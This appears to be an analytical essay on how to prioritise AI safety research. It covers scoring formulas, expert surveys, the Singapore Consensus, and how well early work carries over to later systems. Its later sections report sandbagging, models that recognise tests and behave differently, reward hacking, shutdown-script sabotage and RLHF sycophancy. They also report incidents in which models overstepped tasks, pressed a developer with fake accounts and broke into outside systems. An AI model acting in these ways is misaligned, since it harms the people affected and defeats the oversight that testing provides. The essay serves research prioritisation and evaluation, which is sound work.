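For example, suppose one team is developing a way to detect hidden aims and another a way to remove them. Either method alone would lower the risk by one point, but the two together would lower it by eight. If each team has an independent 20% chance of success, and we ignore c and k, each project scores 0.2 points on its own, or 0.4 in total. But there is a 4% chance that both succeed and a 32% chance that exactly one does, so funding both is worth 0.64 points. A funder who scored them separately might wrongly reject both.

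When solutions are substitutes, scoring them separately overstates their combined value. Two methods of catching a deceptive model may each remove four points of risk on their own but only five together, so once one method works, the other removes only one more point. It is therefore better to score strongly interacting projects in combination, and to rescore everything when somebody solves a major problem.

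### The case for a portfolio

Woodside and Hendrycks decline to name a single most important problem, "for reasons of diversification", and recommend a portfolio instead. An investor's reason for diversifying, which is to avoid large losses, doesn't directly apply to safety research. If the aim is to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, a project that reliably removes 0.01 points of risk is no better than a gamble that removes the same amount on average.

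A stronger reason is that returns diminish. If they follow Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve, a community does best by dividing its resources among problems in proportion to the risk it would remove by doubling the effort on each. If the values in our example measured those gains, a little over 60% should go to tests for hidden aims, about a quarter to theory and the rest to product reliability. Even a project with a quarter of the top score should get some money.

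Spreading work across several problems also helps people learn which ones they can solve. Woodside and Hendrycks expect that the community may have to cut back some of their research areas if these prove intractable or make AI systems more capable. Finding this out from a small programme takes fewer resources than finding it out from a large one. But some problems need a minimum effort before they produce any results, so a portfolio spread too thinly could leave every problem unsolved.

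An individual researcher can usually do the most good by specialising in a problem that suits their skills and has too few people working on it, rather than dividing their time among ten problems. It takes years to become expert in one, and a single person's work barely changes the returns in a large field.

### Research or advocacy

The same criteria might favour work outside research. Dickens argues that funders should prioritise advocacy for AI safety policy over technical research, mainly because advocacy is much more neglected. AI companies and philanthropists both fund technical research, but in his view companies spend their policy money mostly on opposing safety regulation. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while Redwood Research received a single grant of more than $36 million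 for technical work.

Dickens also thinks advocacy has better prospects than alignment research. He believes researchers are nowhere near solving alignment, whereas California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and only the governor's veto stopped it. He thinks most safety work is most useful if transformative AI is decades away, but in 2025 he put the chance of it arriving within five years at 25–75%.

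Charbel-Raphael, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, adds an argument about c in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). He expects AI to speed up technical safety research but not, by default, the human work of reaching agreement. If so, early research is more likely than early advocacy to duplicate work that would have happened anyway. He estimates that American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since his organisation does advocacy.

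Neglectedness is harder to measure than these figures suggest. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* counted only three policy grants from the largest funder in 2025, and a reader then named five more above a million dollars. The result can also depend on whether we measure money or people. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), which traces 18 research directions through 323 events since 2005, finds that funding and research attention rarely match and that one tends to lag the other by years.

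A small budget is also weaker evidence of high returns in lobbying than in research, because lobbyists have opponents. Eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2025. Doubling the Action Fund's $310,000 would raise its share of the combined spending only from 0.3% to 0.6%. But influence doesn't depend only on spending. Dickens cites a 2009 book on lobbying which found that most factors did not predict who would win, and that one of the best predictors was how many former policymakers a side employed.

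It may also be hard to make politicians care. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* says better information can win some people over, but only to a limited extent. It also recommends taking the level of interest as given and designing policies that reduce AI risk while serving goals governments already have. Advocacy can also do harm. Dickens thinks past warnings about the importance of AI encouraged some people to build it, and he wants advocates to stress the danger instead.

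In Dickens's own model, the choice between funding policy and technical research depends heavily on how optimistic one is about alignment. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), he guesses that solving alignment would cost about $100 billion and that people will spend about $1 billion, though he is very uncertain about both figures. On these guesses, a donation to policy does about three times as much good as one to technical research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raise the ratio above a thousand. If the chance of solving alignment without government intervention is close to even, research does more good. The model therefore favors research for anyone who shares Leike's or Dalrymple's optimism about current methods. Dickens says that he made the numbers up and that he built the model after deciding to donate to policy.

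We can also apply the formula to advocacy. Charbel-Raphael reports that Greenblatt now puts the risk of AI takeover at about 45% with roughly today's level of effort and 19% (up from an earlier 7%) under a strong international agreement. That makes R about 26 points, far more than for any project in our example. If we guess that c is 0.2 and k is 0.6, an advocacy project would match the tests for hidden aims by raising the chance of such an agreement by about half a percentage point. That is a lot to expect of one project, although weaker agreements would also reduce the risk. The guess for k matters here as well. A commenter on *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* worries that campaigns for mandatory testing could do harm if the tests don't suit future systems that keep learning after release.

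Research and advocacy also depend on each other. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens writes that nobody knows how to write safety regulations that would prevent extinction, so he wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe. Such a ban could end well only if researchers used the time to learn how to make AI safe and prove it. Technical research becomes more valuable if advocates succeed, because it has more time to produce useful results and governments are more likely to require developers to use them. The shortage of advocates is a good reason to give them a larger share of new money, but not to cut funding for the research that their preferred policy depends on.

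## What published research agendas put first

Woodside and Hendrycks scored their twelve problems themselves. In 2025 and 2026, larger groups tried to set priorities for safety research. Some asked experts to score individual areas or projects, and others brought together more than a hundred people to agree on a text. Most favour tests for dangerous abilities and better oversight of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. They differ more on theory, security and how much depends on governments.

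### A survey of 53 experts

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranked areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure, which earlier overviews had described without ranking. The team listed 105 areas and invited 515 people, mainly researchers who had written papers it had picked as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them replied. They chose the fields they knew from 20 broad categories and rated the areas within them, so an area had about five raters on average.

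Raters used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25. Only 76 areas had at least three ratings on both statements.

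| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
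| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 53 | Theories of rational decision | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 |
| 74 | Why very large networks still generalise well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Which solutions training algorithms tend to find | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training reduces a model's errors | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms rather than removing their causes. The bottom three are all theories of how neural networks learn. Raters gave these three low marks for both tractability and importance. A two-year horizon counts against theory only in the tractability rating, so it doesn't explain the low marks for importance.

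Several security problems scored high for importance but low for tractability. The gap was largest for controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces, which scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Raters also thought $10 million would pay for little progress in finding information that a model contains but does not report (4.25 for importance, 3.25 for tractability). O'Brien and colleagues conclude that such problems probably need larger programmes lasting several years.

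The exact order means little because few people rated each area. Only three rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, its score would have dropped to 18.4 and its rank to sixth. The evidence is better for detecting hidden abilities, which ranked sixth with a score of 18.59. Sixteen people rated it, more than any other area, and their ratings were close, typically about half a point from the average.

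Raters disagreed most about building AI systems that engineers can mathematically prove are safe. Twelve raters gave this middling average scores of 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability, but individual ratings typically differed from these averages by more than 1.5 points. Some raters evidently thought it was among the best things to fund, and others thought it was nearly worthless. A funder who saw only the averages would miss this disagreement and think the idea was mediocre.

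The 29 areas without enough ratings include everything under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability. One of the 29 is research on preventing AI from concentrating power in a few hands, and its lack of ratings doesn't mean it scored low. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm from the centralisation of power above 10% even if society takes pragmatic steps to reduce it.

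Respondents rated fields they worked in, so they may have favoured their own research. Nobody can check this because the survey was anonymous. All but one of the 53 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues consider this broad optimism a strong signal for funders, but we would expect it anyway, because people tend to choose fields they think are important and promising.

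The survey also measured only part of a project's value. Importance and tractability correspond roughly to R and s in the formula for comparing projects, but the survey did not cover c, the chance that others would do the work anyway, or k, the chance that the results will still apply to the systems that pose the main danger. Companies and government institutes were already testing models for help with weapons and hacking in 2025, so c may be high for two of the top five areas. O'Brien and colleagues think this testing still gets too little money for its importance.

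### Security priorities

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for AI security. In the paper, AI security covers protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage, using AI to defend other software, and containing AI agents that might attack the computers they run on. Most of its authors work at the research organisation RAND or at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems.

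The team interviewed five senior specialists and drew up about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts, half of them from industry, suggested more and then scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each would take, and two researchers searched public sources for existing work. The team then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

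Before averaging, the team converted importance scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. Woodside and Hendrycks's dots could not show such large differences. The team estimated neglectedness from the number of existing efforts. If four groups already work on a problem, the formula assigns a fifth group a fifth of the value. A logarithmic curve would give a similar result, but the formula counts a small team and a national programme as equal.

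| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government sharing of intelligence on threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Rules for what AI agents may do and access | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Hardware that protects a model's data even while it runs | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
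| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| Standards for testing security by simulated attack | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Recommendations for responding to AI incidents | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| Public hub of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Ranking projects by importance gives a very different order from ranking them by cost-effectiveness. Protective hardware is about five times as important as a public hub of guidance, but the hub comes out about a hundred times as cost-effective. According to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the most cost-effective projects are basic tools that the field still lacks, while the most important ones tend to need government action or deep technical research. A small funder could reasonably start with the hub. A government would soon run out of projects that cheap, since the hub only needs to be built once, and would have to take on the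 harder ones.

Audit protocols score well on both measures and rank second for cost-effectiveness. The published top ten for cost-effectiveness omits them because they already appear in the list of the most important projects.

The stretched scale makes the importance ranking sensitive to individual opinions. With 14 raters, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would raise a project's average by 6.4 points, and less than 12 points separate first place from tenth.

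There is also a conflict of interest. Irregular sells audits and simulated attacks, its staff helped design the scoring method, and the projects closest to its business ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Outside experts scored importance and effort, but the organisers had recruited them mostly through their own professional networks.

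### The Singapore Consensus

The *Singapore Consensus* of 2025 came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. For each document, organisers drafted a text from existing agendas, participants commented on it over several rounds, and the organisers kept the points that had broad support. Both documents cover only technical research, and neither ranks its topics.

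The 2026 edition divides research into four areas:

- Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe the possible harms are.
- Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it works as specified.
- Control means monitoring a system after its developers have built it, and intervening if necessary.
- Societal resilience prepares society for failures, for example by fixing software flaws faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and sharing reports of incidents.

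In 2025, resilience was part of control. The contributors made it a separate area in 2026 because incidents of misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention was not enough. They also added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which companies had begun to deploy widely.

The 2026 edition singles out three topics as critical after the events of the previous year. The first is the growing misuse of AI, especially for hacking and for making sexual images of people without their consent. The second is the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and which the contributors estimate are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. The third is how to evaluate, align and control systems that may undermine human oversight. Bostrom's argument mainly concerns the third topic, since the other two are mostly about what people do with AI.

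### The technical problems behind the priorities

#### Tests that a model can recognise

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. If the test measures dangerous abilities, the model may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 1% of the situations it believes are real. A thousand tests would then reveal about one failure, so its developers would estimate a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate.

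Developers could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognised a test, but a model can recognise a test without showing it in its output. When the testing group Apollo Research examined Claude Opus 4.6, the model's output mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends removing clues that reveal a test, making tests harder to game, and giving outside testers secure access to detect and counteract the problem.

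A more basic limitation of tests is that a system may be capable of worse behaviour than any the testers find. In one competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems that were already in use and that their developers had presumably tested.

#### Predicting new abilities

The survey's top-ranked area is predicting dangerous abilities before a model has them. Making a model larger can give it unexpected abilities, such as multi-step reasoning. Researchers measure how smaller models perform on particular tasks and extrapolate to larger ones. Good forecasts would give developers time to prepare safeguards. One respondent worried that forecasts might also help developers build more capable models, which could cancel out the benefit.

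#### Models that anyone can modify

The company that runs a closed model can filter its answers and cut off users who misuse it. With an open-weight model, users can switch off the filters and retrain the model to remove its refusals. Its developer therefore has to make the model itself hard to misuse before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

One approach is to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but so far a few hundred steps of further training have been enough to restore what the best of these methods removed. Filtering the knowledge out of the training data works better. In one experiment, filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as methods applied after training did. Nobody yet knows which other abilities this would work for.

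#### AI systems that supervise AI systems

Developers increasingly use AI to check other AI, including in safety tests. This lets people supervise far more work, but they must also check whether the supervising system is trustworthy, which is no easier than checking the system it supervises. Researchers are studying whether a weaker but more trusted system can oversee a stronger one, for example by using more computing power or by judging a debate between two strong systems. The Singapore Consensus warns that such methods could also help companies build systems too capable for people to monitor.

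#### Groups of agents

In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, every topic on interactions between agents ranked in the top 30. An agent that is safe alone may not be safe among other agents. A self-driving car might learn to drive safely among human drivers and still cause accidents among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. Agents may also collude, or pass errors along a chain until a small mistake becomes a serious one. Such failures are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

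#### Models that misbehave on purpose

In May 2026 Ryan Greenblatt published his priorities, one of which was to build better model organisms. These are AI models in which researchers deliberately create bad behaviour to test their methods.

Many existing model organisms are too fragile to be good tests of methods for removing bad behaviour. Greenblatt's colleagues at Redwood Research found that training a model to talk like a pirate removed the bad behaviour from many of them, including several that copied well-known experiments. If almost any training removes a model's bad behaviour, the success of a sophisticated method on that model doesn't show that the method would work on a system whose bad aims are more deeply rooted. Better model organisms would therefore make research on many other problems more reliable, which is a good reason to build them early.

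#### Systems that pursue high scores

Greenblatt also wants tests of systems that pursue high scores. Training rewards a model for doing well on a measure its developers choose, so the model might learn to pursue a high score rather than do the task. In a recent interview with Patel, Greenblatt discussed how this could progress from cheating on tasks to an AI takeover.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from Apollo Research, includes the question of whether reward-seeking models are harder to align. The greatest concern is a model that pleases its overseers now so that it can pursue some other goal later, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. One way to detect reward seeking would be to give copies of a model the same user request but different information about what the graders reward. If the copies' behaviour changes with that information, the model is following the graders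 rather than the user.

### Where the lists differ

| List | Who chose | Main harms considered | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | 53 researchers, about five per area | Over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage | Predicting and testing dangerous abilities; monitoring agents |
| *Singapore Consensus*, 2025 | More than 100 participants from 11 countries | Misuse, malfunction and loss of control | No ranking; assessment, development and control |
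| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* | More than 100 contributors from 13 countries | Misuse, malfunction and loss of control | Misuse, open-weight models and systems that undermine oversight |
| Gekker and colleagues, 2026 | 14 experts on importance, 7 on effort | Theft, sabotage and cyberattack | Deterrence if ranked by importance; a guidance hub if ranked by cost-effectiveness |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | One researcher | AI takeover | Better model organisms; tests of systems that pursue high scores |

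Where the lists overlap, they mostly agree. In both scoring exercises, experts considered protective hardware important but difficult. Oversight of agents ranks near the top of both, and the Singapore contributors wrote a companion report about agents. But the opinions are not fully independent. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, for example, commented on the survey, contributed to the first Singapore Consensus and is an author of *AI Security Priorities*.

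Some of the disagreement comes from different expectations about timing. O'Brien and colleagues asked what money could achieve in two years. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) notes that the leaders of one large AI company expected to automate AI research fully by mid-2027. If they are right, a two-year project that starts in December 2026 will finish too late to affect it, and tests for the next few models are a better use of money. The Singapore contributors also think better tests of dangerous abilities may be critical within months. For anyone who expects the transition to take decades, theory deserves a much higher rank than the survey respondents gave it.

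The lists also address different dangers. In the survey, preventing a $10 billion cyberattack and preventing human extinction could both earn a 5 for importance, so a funder who cares most about permanent disasters can use its information on tractability but has to judge importance separately. Greenblatt's priorities best suit someone mainly worried about a takeover, and the security agenda best suits someone who expects states to steal or sabotage advanced AI.

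Some dangers hardly appear in any of the lists. Experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues also put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% both for environmental damage and for inequality and unemployment, even with pragmatic countermeasures. Technical research on AI models can do little about either, so a list of technical projects will tend to omit them, however serious they are.

Priorities also depend on who is supposed to act. Only a government can adopt a national deterrence strategy, which ranked first for importance in the security agenda. The survey and both Singapore documents exclude policy, so they could not list such a strategy. A small research group can build model organisms alone, but realistic tests of the newest systems require the cooperation of the companies that own them. Those companies have limited staff for this work. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make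 up less than 5% of the workforce at each of five large AI developers.

A consensus document tends to include topics that many parties can accept. The Singapore contributors include employees of rival companies and people from rival countries, and they highlight "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors can share without losing much. Examples are filters for harmful training data and shared reports of incidents. Research that would put one company or country at a disadvantage is less likely to be included. Leaving out a ranking also makes agreement easier, and the contributors acknowledge that they do not all agree on how to prioritise the topics.

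For this reason, a topic's omission from the consensus is weak evidence about its value, while inclusion is stronger evidence, especially when some contributors had a reason to object. AI companies might prefer to avoid the suggestion that their products could escape human control, yet their employees helped write a document that calls for research on that possibility.

All the lists probably favour problems that researchers already know how to work on. Arb Research says its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind that people can already write papers about. The survey's raters had to judge whether $10 million would bring measurable progress, which is hard to do for an idea nobody has had yet. If alignment needs a fundamentally new idea, these lists are unlikely to include it.

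## Whether early results carry over to later systems

Researchers can study most of the problems on these lists on current models. The formula for comparing projects discounts such work by k, the chance that a result still applies to the systems that pose the main danger. For a new project, k is a guess, but we can check how older work has fared. Three pieces of safety research date from 2014 to 2017, before large language models, and their authors had quite different systems in mind. They are famous partly because of what happened afterwards, so we can't use them to estimate what share of early work lasts, but they suggest why some of it does.

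### A theory of ideal agents

In 2014 Soares and his colleague Benja Fallenstein wrote a research agenda for MIRI. Nobody knew how engineers would build a superintelligence, so they looked for problems that would arise with any very capable reasoner, whatever its design. They asked how an agent should make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about, and how sure it should be of mathematical claims it has not had time to prove. They also asked how people could correct an agent after switching it on.

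An off switch shows why that last problem is hard. Suppose an agent expects to gain 10 units of value by finishing its task, and nothing if someone switches it off. It has a reason to block the switch. If its designers promise it 12 units for shutting down, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If they make the two outcomes equal, it has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into any successor. Soares, Fallenstein and two colleagues analysed this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015) but did not solve it.

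MIRI had more success with mathematical uncertainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can assign probabilities to mathematical claims so well that no efficient betting strategy with limited losses can win unlimited money from it. The proof still holds, but it has had little bearing on how developers make language models. They adjust billions of numbers in a model until it predicts text well, then train it further on tasks, rather than writing down rules for how it should reason.

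In 2017 MIRI started a second, mostly unpublished research programme, which it said at the end of 2020 had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it was putting policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI did not conclude that the problems of 2014 were unreal, and at least one of them, the off-switch problem, has come up again. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, found that some OpenAI models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems, in some runs even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. MIRI's analysis may not explain this, because it assumes an agent that weighs up expected value, while a language model may resist simply because training rewarded it for finishing tasks.

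The case for MIRI studying neural networks is clearer now than it was in 2014, when language models could barely write a coherent paragraph. Two years later, Kumar still expected human-level AI to have a different design. Part of the agenda's value may also lie in the people involved, as well as its theorems. Christiano wrote a 2014 paper with MIRI researchers on how programs that can read each other's code could cooperate, and Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. The agenda could also prove more useful if AI systems eventually design successors that are closer to ideal agents than today's models are.

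### Five concrete problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) started instead from the machine learning of its day. It defined five problems and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. Its authors included Christiano, Olah and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes it as the paper that turned the philosophical concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda.

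| Problem | Example from 2016 | Form in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker | An agent harms outsiders while doing its task |
| Reward hacking | It covers up a mess so that it no longer sees one | An agent cheats on a task or exploits a flaw in the grading |
| Scalable oversight | Its owner has no time to check everything it does | People can't judge work that is beyond their own abilities |
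| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | An agent experiments on real computers that it takes for simulated ones |
| Distributional shift | Habits it learned in one kind of building are dangerous in another | A model behaves differently in use than in tests |

Researchers have not solved any of the five problems, and three of them appeared in incidents in 2026. In July the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts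 to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

UK AISI also describes a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. It did no damage, but it set off a security alert.

One remedy that Amodei and his co-authors suggested was to let a system explore in a simulation, and developers now do this routinely. It fails if the simulation isn't isolated from real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. The models then broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found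 no further incidents as serious.

The early definitions of safety problems have lasted well, but many of the early remedies have not. For example, researchers spent several years on formulas that would penalise a system for disturbing its surroundings, but developers of language models mostly rely on instructions, training and restricted permissions.

The paper's foresight is less impressive than the table suggests, because its categories are broad. The July incident could count as a side effect, reward hacking or unsafe exploration, and categories that broad will fit most accidents. Even so, none of the five deals directly with a system that hides its aims or recognises a test, which are two of the main worries of 2026. Roytburg and Miller credit the agenda with giving rise to research on alignment, control and interpretability, but some of that work also grew out of MIRI's. Companies would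 have run into reward hacking without the paper, since it spoils their products, but the paper may have saved them a few years by describing the problem clearly in advance.

### Learning from human preferences

In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train systems for goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour, A and B, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score such that

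chance that the person prefers A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The system then practises using scores from the reward model, which can score far more attempts than a person could. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

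The method carried over to systems very unlike the ones its inventors tested. In 2022 OpenAI used it on language models. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times larger. The method then became a standard part of training chatbots. It worked for both robots and language because it requires little more than people who can tell which of two outputs is better.

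Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people to judge a model's output, so it gets less reliable as models take on work that people can't easily check. In 2017, a simulated robot hand trained this way learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it looked as if it were grasping it. Language models have learned to flatter users. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, within days of releasing it, because the model agreed with users too readily, and the company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that RLHF made models better at convincing people under time pressure without making them better at the task. People accepted wrong answers about 24% more often on reading questions and 18% more often on programming problems.

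Of the three cases, this one has been adopted most widely, but that doesn't show that it made a disaster less likely. The method also made chatbots much more useful, which attracted money and probably brought more powerful systems sooner. Other researchers were already working on learning from preferences, so somebody would probably have found a similar method soon. The method's inventors also worked at the companies that later built the leading systems, an advantage most safety researchers don't have.

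### Planning a few steps ahead

Google DeepMind's safety researchers have tried to plan around the uncertainty in k. Some harms are too severe to learn from after they happen, so developers have to prepare before there is clear evidence of the abilities that would cause them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma". The researchers respond by working on dangers whose causes they can already foresee and leaving more speculative ones for later.

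"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" covers neural networks that developers train in broadly the current way, with abilities up to those of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for later work. It describes the arrival of very powerful systems by 2030 as plausible, so it favours protections that developers can quickly add to existing training methods. Some other approaches offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time.

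The plan assumes what Shah and colleagues call continuity. They expect no large jumps in general ability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. If they are right, developers can test their methods on each new generation of models and find out which assumptions no longer hold. A method then has to work only for the next several increases in scale, not for arbitrarily capable systems.

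Suppose a safety method has a 90% chance of still working after each increase in scale. If nobody repairs it, it has only a 35% chance of still working after ten increases. This does little harm if developers find and fix each fault before the next increase. But if a single jump is as large as ten ordinary increases, developers can't repair the method partway through, so its chance of still working afterward is only 35%.

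Shah and colleagues think that if one step led from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. Work that doesn't depend on the details of current models, such as MIRI's theory, would then be worth relatively more, and the case for limiting how far a company may scale up in one step would be strong. People might be unable to answer some questions until they could study the advanced system itself.

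Continuity relates ability to effort, not to calendar time, so it could hold and still leave researchers too little time. Suppose they need three months to check whether their methods still work on a new generation of models. If a generation takes a year, they have nine months left to fix any problems. If AI systems take over AI research and a generation takes one month, three generations pass during each check. Shah and colleagues think such acceleration is plausible, and say that AI may have to do more of the safety work too.

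Overall ability can also grow smoothly while a particular behaviour changes abruptly. A system planning what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn would need only an opportunity to act for its behaviour to change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that allow people to monitor models and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. This shows that experts who watch these properties closely can misjudge how long they will last, but it doesn't refute continuity, since companies rarely disclose how much effort went into each new model.

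### Whether safety tests keep their meaning

Testing each generation works only if the tests still measure what they used to. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers the institute's tests of models before release. In one of these tests, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

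Anthropic's own controlled tests of Mythos 5.2 look much more reassuring. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that in these tests the model was less likely to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

How reassuring this is depends on whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. If it doesn't, its rate of misbehaviour in the tests is also its rate when it suspects nothing. But if it suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios too, and behaved perfectly whenever it did, its rate of misbehaviour when it suspected nothing would be 25 times the rate in the tests as a whole. We can't determine from the results alone where the true rate falls between these extremes.

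Anthropic has some evidence that a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's measurements, which come from examining its models' internal workings during automated behavioural audits. Awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the audit transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, was 36%.

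The 96% and the 43% measure different things. A model can consider that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. Anthropic asks Claude to do this in its published principles. cheema objects that the company reports how often awareness affects a choice but gives little or no estimate of whether it makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

One small experiment did try to measure this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but has stronger safeguards against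 misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A developer whose tests were as easy to recognize as that line made this one would underestimate cheating by a factor of about five. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used a single task. The model may also have taken the extra line as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, in which case it was following instructions better than its predecessor did. But another of peralice's observations also suggests that recognizable tests can underestimate cheating. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of a set of tasks designed to tempt it, yet it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have flaws.

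XenoSpectrum reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5. One explanation is better training and the other is that the models notice when they are being tested, though both could be true. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz, who reviews these releases in detail, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low.

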